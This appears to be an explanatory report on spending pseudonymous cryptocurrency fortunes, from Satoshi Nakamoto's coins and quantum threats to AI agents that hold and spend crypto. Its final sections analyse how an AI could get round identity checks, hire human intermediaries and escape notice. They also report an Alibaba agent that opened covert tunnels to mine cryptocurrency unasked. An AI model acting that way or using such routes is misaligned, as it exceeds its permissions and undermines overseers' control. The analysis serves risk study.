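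| Over-the-counter broker | 5 | The same, though fewer employees may know | Coins going to the broker, if analysts know its addresses |
| Loan of half the coins' value | 9 | The same | Coins going to the lender, and coming back after repayment |
| Direct payment | 5 | Whatever the purchase requires, such as a delivery address | Coins going to the seller, and probably on to an exchange |

The exchange's checks would probably not stop the sale. Nakamoto presumably has a passport, and could sign a message with the key to a mining reward from 2009. The ledger would support Nakamoto's claim to have mined the coins, which it didn't do for Zhimin Qian. The problem is that the exchange's staff would learn who Nakamoto is.

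A firm can keep a secret like that, as Galaxy did for its client. But a court or a tax office can demand the name, and employees can leak it. Suppose ten people know, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in any given year. Over ten years, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

With three people it falls to 26%. These figures are made up too, but they show why an owner would prefer a small broker to a large exchange. Paying a seller directly may be the worst choice, because a yacht dealer may have no duty of confidentiality, can look up the coins in a few minutes, and will have to explain them to an exchange later.

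No contract can keep the transfer itself off the ledger. In early December 2026, about 4,000 bitcoin left an address that had sent nothing since February 2019. Observers could see that 70.3 of them went to an address labelled as belonging to the exchange Kraken, according to EconoTimes' *Dormant Bitcoin Address Moves About 4,000 BTC Worth $236 Million* (2026). If those had been Nakamoto's coins, reporters, hackers and litigants would have learned that the keys still worked and which company had the owner's name, though not the name itself.

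Borrowing against the coins also requires moving them, because the lender needs control of them, and it moves more coins than a sale would to raise the same amount. Selling the private key itself would also lead to a transfer, because the buyer could never be sure that Nakamoto hadn't kept a copy and would move the coins immediately.

Any coins Nakamoto mined after May 2010 would be much easier to spend. As Lopp has pointed out, Nakamoto may have kept mining with the public software, which left no distinctive pattern. Five rewards from that period would pay for the same goods. The broker would learn the name of an early miner but not that the miner was Nakamoto, and the public would learn nothing. Nakamoto could therefore have been buying houses for years without moving the famous coins.

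### Exposed keys and the proposals to freeze them

Leaving Nakamoto's coins untouched was once safe, but that is less certain now, because anyone who learns how to calculate a private key from a public one can take them. The 2009 software paid mining rewards straight to the public key, so the public keys for these coins have been visible since the coins were mined. Most newer addresses hide the public key until the owner spends.

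A large enough quantum computer could calculate a wallet's private key from its public key. Roberts (2026), in *A quantum threat to Bitcoin has some asking the unthinkable*, describes a Google report which found that by 2029 such a machine might need as little as nine minutes per wallet. The report counted 6.9 million bitcoin, about a third of all coins in existence, as most vulnerable. Bitcoin insiders told Roberts that 2029 was probably too early. Hiding the public key protects coins only until the owner spends them, because spending reveals it. A payment waits about ten minutes on average for a block, so a machine that fast might sometimes calculate the private key and redirect the coins before the payment was confirmed.

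Some people want to freeze old coins so that a thief with a quantum computer can't steal them. Bitcoin would adopt a new kind of signature that quantum computers can't forge, and set a date by which everybody had to move to it. After that date the network would reject payments from the old addresses, and any coins still there would in effect be destroyed. Supporters want to keep a thief from dumping millions of coins on the market.

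JP Richardson, who runs the wallet company Exodus, opposes a forced upgrade, although he expects somebody to take the old coins eventually if nothing changes. He thinks the effect on the price would be "brutal…but not the end of Bitcoin." Pete Rizzo, a Bitcoin historian, says that destroying other people's coins violates Bitcoin's purpose, and compares the problem to interpreting someone's will. Both told Roberts in April that a forced upgrade would never win enough support among developers.

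Much of the disagreement over a freeze is about whether anyone can still sign transactions with Nakamoto's keys. If the keys are gone, a freeze takes nothing from any owner and keeps about 5% of all bitcoin from a thief. If Nakamoto is alive, it could confiscate $46 billion from Bitcoin's designer. A deadline several years away would reduce that danger, because a living owner could move the coins in time. It would still hurt owners who had forgotten an old wallet and heirs who hadn't yet found one.

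A deadline for moving the coins would also be the best available test of why they haven't moved. Any movement would show that somebody could sign for them. If the date passed without any, the keys would probably be gone, although an owner who had given up on the money, or who feared attention more than losing it, would also leave the coins where they are.

### The first week of December 2026

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two warnings that the US government published on 2 December about discoveries by American AI companies. In one, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." In the other, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat.

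Bitcoin closed near $59,600 on 2 December. The next day, holders sold at a combined loss of about $4 billion, which analysts at the data company Glassnode called the largest one-day loss on record, according to CryptoDesk's *Bitcoin Developers Set a January Deadline After the $4 Billion Capitulation* (2026). Investors also withdrew a net $715.6 million from American funds that hold bitcoin.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the new American standards for resisting quantum computers were unaffected. They are keeping their methods secret and did not name the affected algorithms.

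Bitcoin's holders still don't know whether the discoveries concern the curve that protects their coins. The price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes of the statement, but was back near $43,200 by mid-afternoon. Specialists disagree about how worried to be. CoinLab's *Satoshi-era bitcoin moves hit at least 2,350 BTC in a day* (2026) reports two compatible views. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, wrote that people should no longer consider the curve unconditionally safe. Michael Saylor of Strategy replied that nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical attack.

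Nine prominent developers responded on 3 December with *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues, 2026), in which they promise draft proposals by the end of January 2027 for a quantum-resistant signature and at least one new type of output to use it with. They knew of no concrete attack and had no inside information. Their plan has no activation date (EconoTimes, *Bitcoin Developers Expect Hash-Based Signature Drafts by January 2027*, 2026), and adoption will depend on Bitcoin's users.

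The new signatures would protect only coins that their owners move. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Target End of January 2027 for Quantum-Resistant Proposals* (2026) notes that the plan doesn't settle what happens to the rest, so whether to freeze them remains an open question.

#### Whose early coins moved

Within hours of the NSA's warning, some early owners began moving rewards from 2009 and 2010 to new addresses that hide the public key, without waiting for the new signatures. Chainalysis counted 27 such payments on 3 December, totaling 1,350 bitcoin, more than on any other day in two years. By the next morning the count had reached 93 rewards, or 4,650 bitcoin, and none of the coins had gone to an exchange, according to EconoTimes' *93 Early Bitcoin Rewards Send 4,650 BTC to New Addresses* (2026).

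Most of them probably belong to one miner, who was almost certainly not Nakamoto. All of the blocks from Nakamoto's machine fall in the nonce bands, compared with 19.5% of an ordinary miner's by chance and about 19% of this miner's. EconoTimes calls the analysis unverified, but the early blocks are public and anyone can repeat the count. The same analysis estimates that the miner still has the keys to about 18,550 bitcoin, worth roughly $830 million.

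The 50 bitcoin behind the rumour of 5 December probably came from the same person. They were the reward for block 30,178, from December 2009. The analytics company Arkham had labelled the address as Nakamoto's, and a screenshot of the label spread on social media. Arkham then found that 124 of 130 other early rewards moved since 3 December had moved in a similar way, and concluded that this owner was the likelier source. Mononautical, a developer who works on a website for viewing the ledger, said the block was on a list of possible Nakamoto blocks by mistake. Kairos Research, a consultancy, said it wasn't in the Patoshi set.

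The ledger can't rule out that a thief with a secret way to calculate keys moved these coins. But such a thief could have chosen from 6.9 million exposed coins, some at addresses holding far more than 50 bitcoin. Whoever moved these coins emptied one miner's rewards, one at a time, and left the money in new wallets, which looks much more like an owner protecting an old wallet.

If so, this miner, whose keys still worked after nearly 17 years and who acted within hours of a warning, is a useful comparison for Nakamoto. Nakamoto had a much larger fortune at risk, and moving all 20,500 or so of Nakamoto's rewards would have cost about $14,000 at the fees this miner paid. The coins stayed put, which is slight further evidence that nobody can move them. But a few days is a short time, moving a million coins would have caused a panic, and a patient owner might prefer to wait for signatures that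 solve the problem properly.

### Whether a thief could spend them

Charles Hoskinson has predicted that Nakamoto's coins will be stolen, but it is unclear how much they would benefit the thief. Bitcoin's network would accept the thief's payments, since a calculated key works as well as the original.

At first the public might not recognise a theft, because it would look as if Nakamoto had come back, and the thief could sign a message saying so. An exchange would still ask for a passport and an explanation. The thief would have only the key, without the old drafts and emails that Bitcoin's designer could presumably produce. If the exchange decided that the coins were stolen, the thief would be in the same position as Ilya Lichtenstein after the Bitfinex theft, holding famous coins that very few people would accept.

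A small part would be easier to convert. At the 10–20% discounts that Chainalysis found for openly criminal coins, the thief would have to sell 250 to 280 bitcoin to get $10 million. Dealers would probably want a bigger discount for coins watched this closely. To sell billions of dollars' worth, the thief would need buyers who still wanted bitcoin after learning that someone could forge its signatures, and the theft could destroy most of the coins' value.

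It would also weaken the real Nakamoto's proof of ownership. Today a signature from a 2009 key is excellent evidence that the signer mined the coins. Once people knew that outsiders could calculate those keys, a signature would show only that the signer had the key, and Nakamoto could no longer use one to satisfy an exchange or to claim the coins back in court.

### A sale that nobody is known to have tried

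Court records show at what stage Qian's attempts to buy houses failed, but no exchange, broker or bank is known to have turned Nakamoto away, or to have received a request. The million coins are therefore not evidence that identity checks keep anonymous fortunes out of the economy. If the keys were lost in 2011, the coins would have stayed where they are even if every exchange had accepted anonymous customers.

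Satoshi's case illustrates the problem of publicity more than the problem of passing a broker's checks. An owner with clean coins and a passport could probably satisfy a broker, but even if there were no checks, the owner couldn't stop the whole market from watching the coins leave. Hardly any other holder has this problem to the same degree. Someone with 200 unremarkable bitcoin can move them without affecting the price, and will find the checks a much bigger obstacle than publicity.

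## How AI agents hold and spend cryptocurrency now

An AI agent holding 200 unremarkable bitcoin can sign a transaction as well as a human owner can, but unlike the human, it has no passport to show a broker.

Many AI agents now hold cryptocurrency keys, which means they can sign for the coins. The law gives them no way to own the coins, so a court would not treat the coins as their property. There is also little evidence that any agent has managed for long without a human sponsor to pay its bills, lend it a name or keep its server running, although people often describe such agents as owning money or even supporting themselves.

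### Why an AI can't open an account

Only a legal person, meaning a human being or a legally created organisation such as a company, can own property or be sued. No major legal system counts an AI as a legal person. An account at a bank or an exchange is a contract, so the provider needs a legal person as its customer and must identify that person under its know-your-customer duties. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, notes that an agent has no government-issued identity and can't enter a binding agreement without a legal entity to sponsor it.

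Software can still make a contract on someone else's behalf. Under a model law that nearly all American states have adopted, two programs can make a deal that no human has reviewed, and the deal binds the people or companies using them. An agent can therefore trade through its operator's exchange account. Marino and Juels list several products that let agents spend from a consumer's existing bank account or payment card. The agent needs no identity of its own to use these products because the consumer has already passed the identity checks.

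An AI agent can generate its own blockchain key and receive coins without anyone's permission. If its operator supplied the money, the coins almost certainly belong to the operator. Ownership is less clear when strangers give the agent coins, because a gift needs a recipient who can own it. The operator would usually have the best claim, but courts have rarely had to decide this.

### A company with no members

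The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way around this in 2014. Someone sets up a limited liability company, a common American form of business, and becomes its only member. The company's operating agreement commits it to do whatever a certain program decides. The founder transfers money to the company and then resigns. The company then has no human owner, but as a legal person it can still own coins, sign contracts and go to court.

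A company without members normally has to dissolve, after 90 days under one widely used model statute, but Bayern argued that this is a default rule that the operating agreement can change.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, largely accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. He thought such companies would suit criminals because there would be no human owner to punish. He also doubted that American states would close the loophole, since they compete for company registration fees. Matthew Scherer replied that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would be unlikely to give software legal personality through a gap legislatures had not intended.

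Even if Bayern is right, the company would settle only who owns the coins. A bank or exchange would still ask which people own or control the company, and most compliance departments would reject "nobody" as an answer. The company could hire a human manager to deal with the bank, but then it would depend on that manager's name and honesty. Xu similarly points out that shell companies and trusts still need human directors or beneficiaries.

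### Three agents that held money

The best-known rich agent is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey built from an openly available language model and connected to the social network X. In 2024 the bot wrote that it had received a $50,000 grant from the investor Marc Andreessen, though Daily Dot reported that people were questioning how autonomous the project was. That October, traders launched a joke token called GOAT, inspired by the bot's posts. Agnew reports in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that the token's rising price soon made the bot's share worth more than $1 million.

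Ayrey controlled the wallet. In a statement reported in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he promised to leave the bot's tokens alone until there was a transparent way to make decisions about them, and to transfer the wallet to a trust or something similar. He told Agnew that he also chose among the bot's possible outputs, and that it had persuaded him to do things on its behalf.

By January 2025 Ayrey had set up a foundation to hold Truth Terminal's wallets and intellectual property, and recruited a council of people to act as the bot's agents and advocates. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* reports that he compared the arrangement to guardianship. The comparison is imperfect because a child with a guardian owns property and the bot doesn't. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange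 trading of FARTCOIN*, Ayrey meant the foundation to be temporary and the bot to eventually become an autonomous entity.

By then the wallets held more than 500 kinds of joke token, mostly donated, with a paper value of $43 million. CryptoRank reported that the bot could hardly sell them without sharply lowering their prices. Anyone with a million bitcoin would face the same problem, though much less severely. Ayrey and a finance committee discussed how to sell part of the bot's holding of one token, FARTCOIN, without disrupting the market, then accepted a private offer from an anonymous buyer. After Ayrey disclosed the sale, CoinGape reported that the token had fallen more than 16% in 24 hours.

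The trading agent Lobstar Wilde had more freedom to make mistakes. On 20 February 2026 its creator, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, gave it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn this into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named LOBSTAR and gave the agent 5% of the supply. ForkLog reports that a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, saying an uncle needed treatment for tetanus caught from a lobster. The agent sent all its LOBSTAR tokens instead.

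Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) values the 52.4 million tokens the agent sent at $441,788 and reports that it probably got a decimal place wrong. ForkLog estimates their value at about $250,000. The recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000. No bank could reverse the transfer, and any legal right to demand the tokens back presumably belonged to Pash.

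The third agent, AIXBT, comments on cryptocurrency markets. In March 2025 it lost about 55 ether, worth around $100,000. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that the bot posted that it had been "baited" into sending the money, while its maintainer blamed a hacker who had got into the control dashboard and queued two malicious replies. The maintainer was in a better position to know, and the bot gave the wrong amount. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the team behind the bot paused the dashboard and moved the keys.

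| Agent | Largest reported sum | Where the money came from | Who had control besides the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | $43 million on paper | A grant and donated tokens | Ayrey, then a foundation |
| Lobstar Wilde | $50,000 in SOL, plus tokens worth up to $442,000 on paper | Pash and strangers' gifts | Presumably Pash, who supplied the wallet |
| AIXBT | $100,000 stolen | Not reported | Its human team |

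### One payment, from request to receipt

Suppose Alice asks an agent to compare house prices, and the agent needs a figure that a data company sells for 3 cents. The fee for paying by card could be larger than the price. The agent can instead use x402, a payment standard that Coinbase launched in May 2025.

The agent requests the figure as it would any web page. The company's server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price, an address and the tokens it accepts. The agent's wallet signs a transfer of 3 cents in USDC. Once the transfer goes through on Base, a blockchain run by Coinbase, the server sends the figure. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) explains that Alice's agent needs no account with the company, no access code and no human approval. The blockchain fee is less than a cent.

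The code dates from the 1990s, when the web's designers reserved it for small payments that never caught on. Allen and colleagues blame limited human attention more than technology for that failure. Deciding whether an article is worth 3 cents takes more effort than such a small sum justifies, and cryptocurrency didn't change that. An agent can make such decisions quickly, within limits its user sets once.

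The data company learns an address from this payment but not who Alice is or whether she agreed to it. That hardly matters for a 3-cent figure, but the airline and the card company would want to know that she had authorised a $900 flight. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 with a group of payment companies, is meant to give them that evidence. It works with cards as well as stablecoins. Alice signs a "mandate", a digital statement of what the agent may buy and under what conditions, and a second mandate records the exact flight and price. If she later disputes the charge, the parties can compare what she authorised with what the agent bought. The payment itself may still go through x402.

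### What the coins can buy

By September 2026, x402 had carried more than 138 million payments on Base, according to Chainalysis. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports the same total. Including other blockchains, the total is more than 165 million payments worth over $50 million, according to FintecDaily. The XRP Ledger alone carried 8 million payments in a month, according to *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026).

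x402's payment count is more impressive than the amount of money it has moved. The Chinese-language laundering networks in Chainalysis's earlier study handled nearly as much in a day as x402 had in well over a year. About 87% of x402 payments were for 10 cents or less. If that share holds on every blockchain, those small payments total at most about $14 million, and the other 13% of payments account for more than 70% of the money. The figures count payments made through x402, which is intended for agents but can also be used by ordinary scripts. Marino and Juels note that it is hard to tell an agent's transactions from a person's on the ledger.

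Most of what agents buy this way is digital. The largest category is access to AI models, at perhaps 2 cents for an answer or 8 cents for a piece of code, followed by data and web searches. Wallets in the US account for 88.1% of the spending on models. Sellers usually don't ask for a name when they are paid through x402 itself.

AI agents can buy from a growing number of sellers. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, lets site owners charge AI programs for reading their pages. BanklessTimes' *Coinbase and AWS Integrate x402 to Let AI Agents Pay With Crypto* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business has added x402 to similar services. This helps Amazon's customers charge agents but does not itself let an agent rent Amazon's computers anonymously.

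Renting computers is harder. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) names companies that resell access to language models for cryptocurrency, but describes cloud services that accept it as only emerging. Large cloud companies generally want an account in somebody's name and a card or bank account to charge. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models could do much of the technical work of setting up rented machines but had particular trouble with identity verification. Better models may get past some identity checks, but they still won't have genuine identity documents of their own.

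Agents can also hire people for errands and pay them in stablecoins through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. Workers may not care who the employer is if they are paid first. But they have to collect parcels or sign for deliveries under their own names, and may need an exchange to convert the stablecoins into money for rent. Established freelance platforms usually check the identity of the people they pay, and often that of the clients too.

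Agents made 98.8% of their payments in USDC, according to Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto*. An agent with bitcoin would therefore usually have to exchange it for USDC, which the issuer, Circle, can freeze.

### Telling sellers who is behind an agent

A seller who deals with an unknown agent may want to know what software it is, whether it does good work and who will pay if something goes wrong. Most schemes built for blockchains address the first two questions.

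Under the Agent-to-Agent protocol, an agent publishes an "Agent Card" listing its skills and where to reach it. The operator writes the card, so it can contain false claims. A proposed Ethereum standard called ERC-8004 adds public registries where others can record how an agent performed. Allen and colleagues object that a permanent record may not be accurate. A registry also favours established agents, and bad reviews appear only after someone has been harmed. Trusted reviewers would help, but they would bring back the central authority that the registry was supposed to replace.

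A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program it is running. If the program is secret, though, a buyer can learn little from the certificate about how it behaves. One proposal is to have a language model inspect the code inside the sealed hardware and publish only its verdict. Nobody yet knows how easily a malicious programmer could fool the model.

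None of this gives a payment firm a person's name. Xu proposes letting agents issue their own digital identities and build reputations, which they could stake as collateral for loans. That might work between agents, but someone with a bad reputation could start again under a new key, and a bank can't meet its legal duties with a reputation score.

Card companies instead build agent payments around a human cardholder. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and ties their payments to a cardholder's account. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, approved agents sign their requests so that shops can tell them from other bots. These schemes should lead many more sellers to accept agents, but they offer little to an agent that has no human cardholder behind it.

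### Whether a wallet makes an agent autonomous

Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that a wallet lets an agent earn, spend and survive on its own. Xu makes the argument more carefully, starting from the point that everything an ordinary agent does ultimately depends on a person who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys. With a blockchain, the agent can make its own key without approval. It can also hire another agent through a smart contract that holds the payment until the work is done, so neither agent needs a court. Xu concludes that agents would no longer need humans to open accounts, sign contracts or process payments.

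Allen and colleagues consider this a misconception, and they first distinguish two meanings of "autonomous". In AI research, the word describes a system that acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules, while in blockchain it describes a program that nobody can tamper with or shut down. A wallet doesn't make an agent more intelligent or prevent an administrator from switching off its server. It only automates payment, so that the agent can buy things without a person approving each purchase. Some banks already offer this too.

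They concede one advantage to blockchains, which process an agent's payments the same way as a person's, while a bank might treat them differently. But Circle can still freeze USDC, which agents mostly use.

The histories of the three agents mostly support the survey. AIXBT's team moved its keys in response to a theft, and Truth Terminal's fortune passed from Ayrey to a foundation that Ayrey designed. Lobstar Wilde comes closest to what Xu describes, since it gave away several hundred thousand dollars' worth of tokens before anyone stopped it, but those tokens were gifts to the agent, held in a wallet that Pash had supplied.

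A better counterexample would be an agent whose key no human can reach. Marino and Juels describe a partnership that lets developers run agents and keep their keys in trusted execution environments spread across a network. If the developer kept no copy of the key and had no way to change the program, nobody could simply take the agent's money. The agent would have much more independence than automated payment requires, but that independence would come from the sealed hardware rather than the wallet. It would still have to buy computing time from somebody and earn enough to pay for it.

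### Whether agents earn more than they cost

Qu and colleagues state the condition for an agent to fund itself over some period:

E[R] ≥ C_model + C_tools + C_cloud + C_fees + C_retries

E[R] is its expected revenue. The costs are language model access, other paid tools, rented computers, blockchain fees and failed attempts. An agent that meets the condition on average can still go bankrupt in a bad month, so it would also need savings.

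One agent reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts in a week and earned about $200, or 10 cents a post. Ten cents would buy five model answers at 2 cents each. Another cited model costs about $1 an hour to run. Using it around the clock would have cost the blogging agent $168 for the week, leaving $32 for everything else. These figures come from different systems and weren't meant to be combined, but they show how thin the margin can be. A second agent with the same idea might earn less, since the web already has so many blog posts.

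Freelance work pays better. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video games. Agents scored below 3% in its first results, but those date from 2025 and are too old to show how current models would do. Even a much higher score would not show that agents can make a profit, because an agent can complete a job and spend more on computing than the client pays. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive benchmark that measured both revenue and costs, and only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions. Falling model prices reduce an agent's costs, but they do the same for every competing agent, so the price of the work may fall too.

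The famous agents' earnings are a poor guide to what other agents can earn. Truth Terminal became rich because people found it funny and sent it tokens. Lobstar Wilde's wallet also received fees from trading in the token that strangers had named after it. Both sources of income depend on public attention, which very few agents can expect.

Agents are spending more on x402, but the payments don't show who put the money in the wallets, so the growth doesn't establish that agents are making money. Grigera Naón describes repeat funding as a sign that developers are making automated purchases part of their everyday work. That seems more like a business paying its software's expenses than software covering its expenses from its own earnings.

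## Whether the checks would bind an AI acting for itself

Most agents that pay for things today are spending a business's money on that business's work. An AI holder, meaning an AI system that controls the keys to some coins and decides for itself how to spend them, would be a different sort of customer. It might have earned the coins, received them as gifts or stolen them. The argument that the usual checks would restrain it has four premises:

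1. An AI cannot pass an identity check in its own right.
2. Coins alone will not buy everything it needs.
3. The people it hires to make up the difference can refuse, rob it or report it.
4. Large flows of money attract attention.

If all four are true, an AI could control billions of dollars' worth of coins and still accomplish little with them outside the ledger. No AI is known to have tried to spend a large fortune against its operator's wishes, so the evidence comes from human holders and from tests of what models can do.

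### From capability to power

The argument fits a general theory that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. Rising capability could give AI systems more power, and enough power could lead to a loss of human control. People who expect superintelligence tend to think nobody can stop capability from turning into power, so they try to ensure that a powerful AI would have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep rising, but they would rather stop that from giving AI systems more power. They count financial controls among the existing layers of protection.

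A follow-up to "AI as Normal Technology", published in the newsletter of the same name, adds that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a model that became a hundred times better at mathematics would still not have a passport.

The theory assumes that organisations decide how much to entrust to an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to prove itself on small tasks before anyone gives it large ones, which is probably how a hospital or a bank would adopt one. Bitcoin requires no such trial period, so an AI with a private key can make a payment of any size on its first day, and a seller who wants the money may not ask about its record.

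Marino and Juels are much more worried, since most payments in coins don't go through a bank. They argue that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, because coins are so easy to exchange for goods and services that acquiring them is almost the same as acquiring resources. An AI might not need anyone to give it access. They cite an agent under development at Alibaba that opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

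They concede that control is still possible at the off-ramps, at companies that keep customers' keys and at stablecoin issuers, and that this makes the dangers milder. But they think an AI could learn to avoid these places. Human experience suggests this depends on the amount. Coins worth $1,000 may be nearly as good as resources, but Zhimin Qian couldn't buy a London house despite holding about 70,000 bitcoin.

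### Real names and false ones

An AI almost certainly can't legally hold an account in its own name, because a bank or exchange needs a legal person as its customer. It might still get an account by pretending to be a person. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested several leading models on the skills an AI would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The institute found that the models were good at using websites that sell computing power and at handling cryptocurrency payments, but struggled with identity checks.

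Those models are long out of date. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute later saw fast increases in these abilities, so it would be unwise to assume that current models are still as weak.

Even a convincing false identity is much less useful than a real one, because an exchange can repeat its checks at any time while it holds the coins. The people who held some of the stolen Bitfinex coins under invented names had to abandon those coins for this reason. An AI would run the same risk with any balance it kept in an account under a false identity.

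Some sellers of AI services now ask for identity documents too. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks for a physical government photo ID in certain cases, and sometimes for a live selfie. It rejects photocopies, scans and digital IDs. The check still happens through a camera, so it works only if the checker can tell a person from an imitation.

The premise therefore holds in law but holds less reliably in practice. An AI could also avoid the problem by using the name of a real person who agrees to help.

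### What an AI would want to buy

A serious objection to the second premise is that an AI needs very little. It doesn't need food or housing, and it mainly needs computing time, which some sellers already offer for cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues build their case on this. They accept that agents would have great difficulty with banks, but an agent that could pay directly for access to a language model and for rented computers would have less need for a bank.

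They also note that such an agent is vulnerable because it runs on a particular company's machines or through an account tied to somebody's identity. If the company shuts that down, the agent stops, however much money it has. Qu and colleagues think that future agents could become less dependent on any one provider. In their view, control by cloud companies and governments would affect how common self-funding agents are but could not rule them out. They add that even a few could matter, as early computer viruses did.

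That may well be right, but it only concerns survival, and a program that pays its own bills on a few rented machines has little use for a fortune. To turn billions of dollars into a comparable amount of power, an AI would need things like buildings, specialised chips, electricity and staff. Few firms sell these in large amounts, and they generally want a contract with someone they can sue. Even a firm that accepted coins would probably have to explain such a large customer to its bank.

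The market where agents can spend coins is also still tiny, with a little over $50 million spent through x402 so far. This premise will weaken as the market grows. For now, coins alone can probably keep an AI running but can't buy anything on an industrial scale.

### The people in between

An AI with coins can hire people who have passports, and Marino and Juels explain why it might find this easier than a human criminal does. Criminals tend not to trust one another, and they can't enforce their agreements in court. A smart contract avoids both problems by holding the payment until the work is done. The person hired might never learn that the employer is an AI, and an honest supplier might not know that anything is wrong.

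But a contract can enforce only what a program can verify. It can pay for a file that passes a test, but it can't check whether a helper who leased a warehouse has let the AI's equipment in or sold it. Anything the helper buys is in the helper's name, and an AI can't sue to get it back. Qian had the same trouble with the broker who apparently robbed her.

An AI might try to keep its helpers loyal through persuasion, but Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that in some tests of AI persuasion the subjects had nothing to lose, and that others asked them to give up only a small sum, such as a £20 bonus that went to charity. They made this prediction before much more capable models existed, so the argument shouldn't rely on it. The prediction also matters less than it seems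 to, because a well-paid helper is not acting against their own interests, at least at first. Keeping the helper loyal becomes harder once they hold property worth far more than their fee.

The number of helpers matters as much as their loyalty. Suppose each one handles $50,000 and has a 1% chance of going to the police. These figures are invented. Moving $10,000 takes one helper, who will probably stay quiet. Moving $10 million takes 200, and the chance that none of them talks is

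0.99^200 ≈ 13%

Moving $10 billion would take 200,000 helpers, and about 2,000 of them would report it. One report might expose only a small part of the money, but it would give investigators a known payment on a public ledger to start from. Using fewer helpers would mean fewer reports, but each helper would handle more money and so could steal more.

### Being noticed and being stopped

Marino and Juels worry that an AI's trading could go unnoticed among everyone else's, since it is hard to tell an agent's transactions from a person's. This is a good objection to the fourth premise when the sums are small. Payments through x402 have averaged about 30 cents, and spending $10 billion at that size would take about 33 billion payments, 200 times as many as everyone has made through x402 so far. Larger payments and the purchases made with them would be easier to notice.

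A better objection is that people often notice a flow of money and fail to stop it, as happened with most of the coins stolen from Bybit in 2025. Attention helps only if someone involved can freeze the funds, such as an exchange or a stablecoin issuer. An AI with bitcoin in its own wallet could keep its coins however closely it was watched.

All four premises therefore hold better for large sums than for small ones, and the third and fourth describe risks that an AI might be willing to take.

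### A thief, Satoshi and an AI

Most of what is known about spending pseudonymous wealth comes from the cases of thieves and fraudsters. Satoshi Nakamoto is the famous exception, but an AI would differ from Nakamoto as well as from the criminals.

| | Thief | Satoshi Nakamoto, if alive and able to sign | AI holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal name | Has one, but using it risks arrest | Presumably has one, but using it would end the pseudonym | None |
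| Fear of prison | Strong | Slight, since no authority is publicly known to have alleged a crime | None, though its helpers may have plenty |
| Need for housing and food | Yes | Yes, but may have other money | None, but it can't act without computing time |
| Patience | Often limited, though some wait for years | Over 16 years so far | Unlimited in principle, but waiting has a cost |
| Simultaneous dealings | A few | A few | Possibly thousands |
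| Dependence on hired people | Moderate | Low, since one broker might be enough | High for anything that needs a body or a signature |

The most important difference is probably that an AI cannot be imprisoned. Exchanges' checks are useful largely because they help the police find people, and the prospect of arrest deters others. An exchange's records pose no comparable threat to an AI. Its operator, if it still has one, could shut it down, and the authorities could seize the machines it runs on, but they would have to find those machines first. The checks would therefore limit an AI mostly because it could be refused service or lose its money, and because human helpers could be scared off.

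Patience is less of an advantage for an AI than it looks. A human thief can get a job and leave the coins alone for a decade, but an AI that keeps running has to pay for computing. If it stops running, it avoids that expense but depends on someone or something else to restart it, and after five years it would be an obsolete model competing with much better ones.

An AI's ability to deal with thousands of people at once is an advantage no human holder has. But the many accounts it controls may behave alike, which would make them easier to recognise than accounts run by a group of money mules.

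### Ten thousand, ten million and ten billion dollars

The table compares three fortunes at $45,000 per bitcoin. The running costs are based on $1 an hour, a figure Qu and colleagues cite for one cheap model. The strongest models would cost more, and prices are falling, so the running costs are only rough guides.

| Fortune | Bitcoin | Computing at $1 an hour | Compared with all x402 spending to September 2026 | Time for the Chinese-language laundering networks to handle it, at $44 million a day |
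|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.22 | One copy for nearly 14 months | 0.02% | 20 seconds |
| $10 million | 222 | About 1,140 copies for a year | 20% | 5.5 hours |
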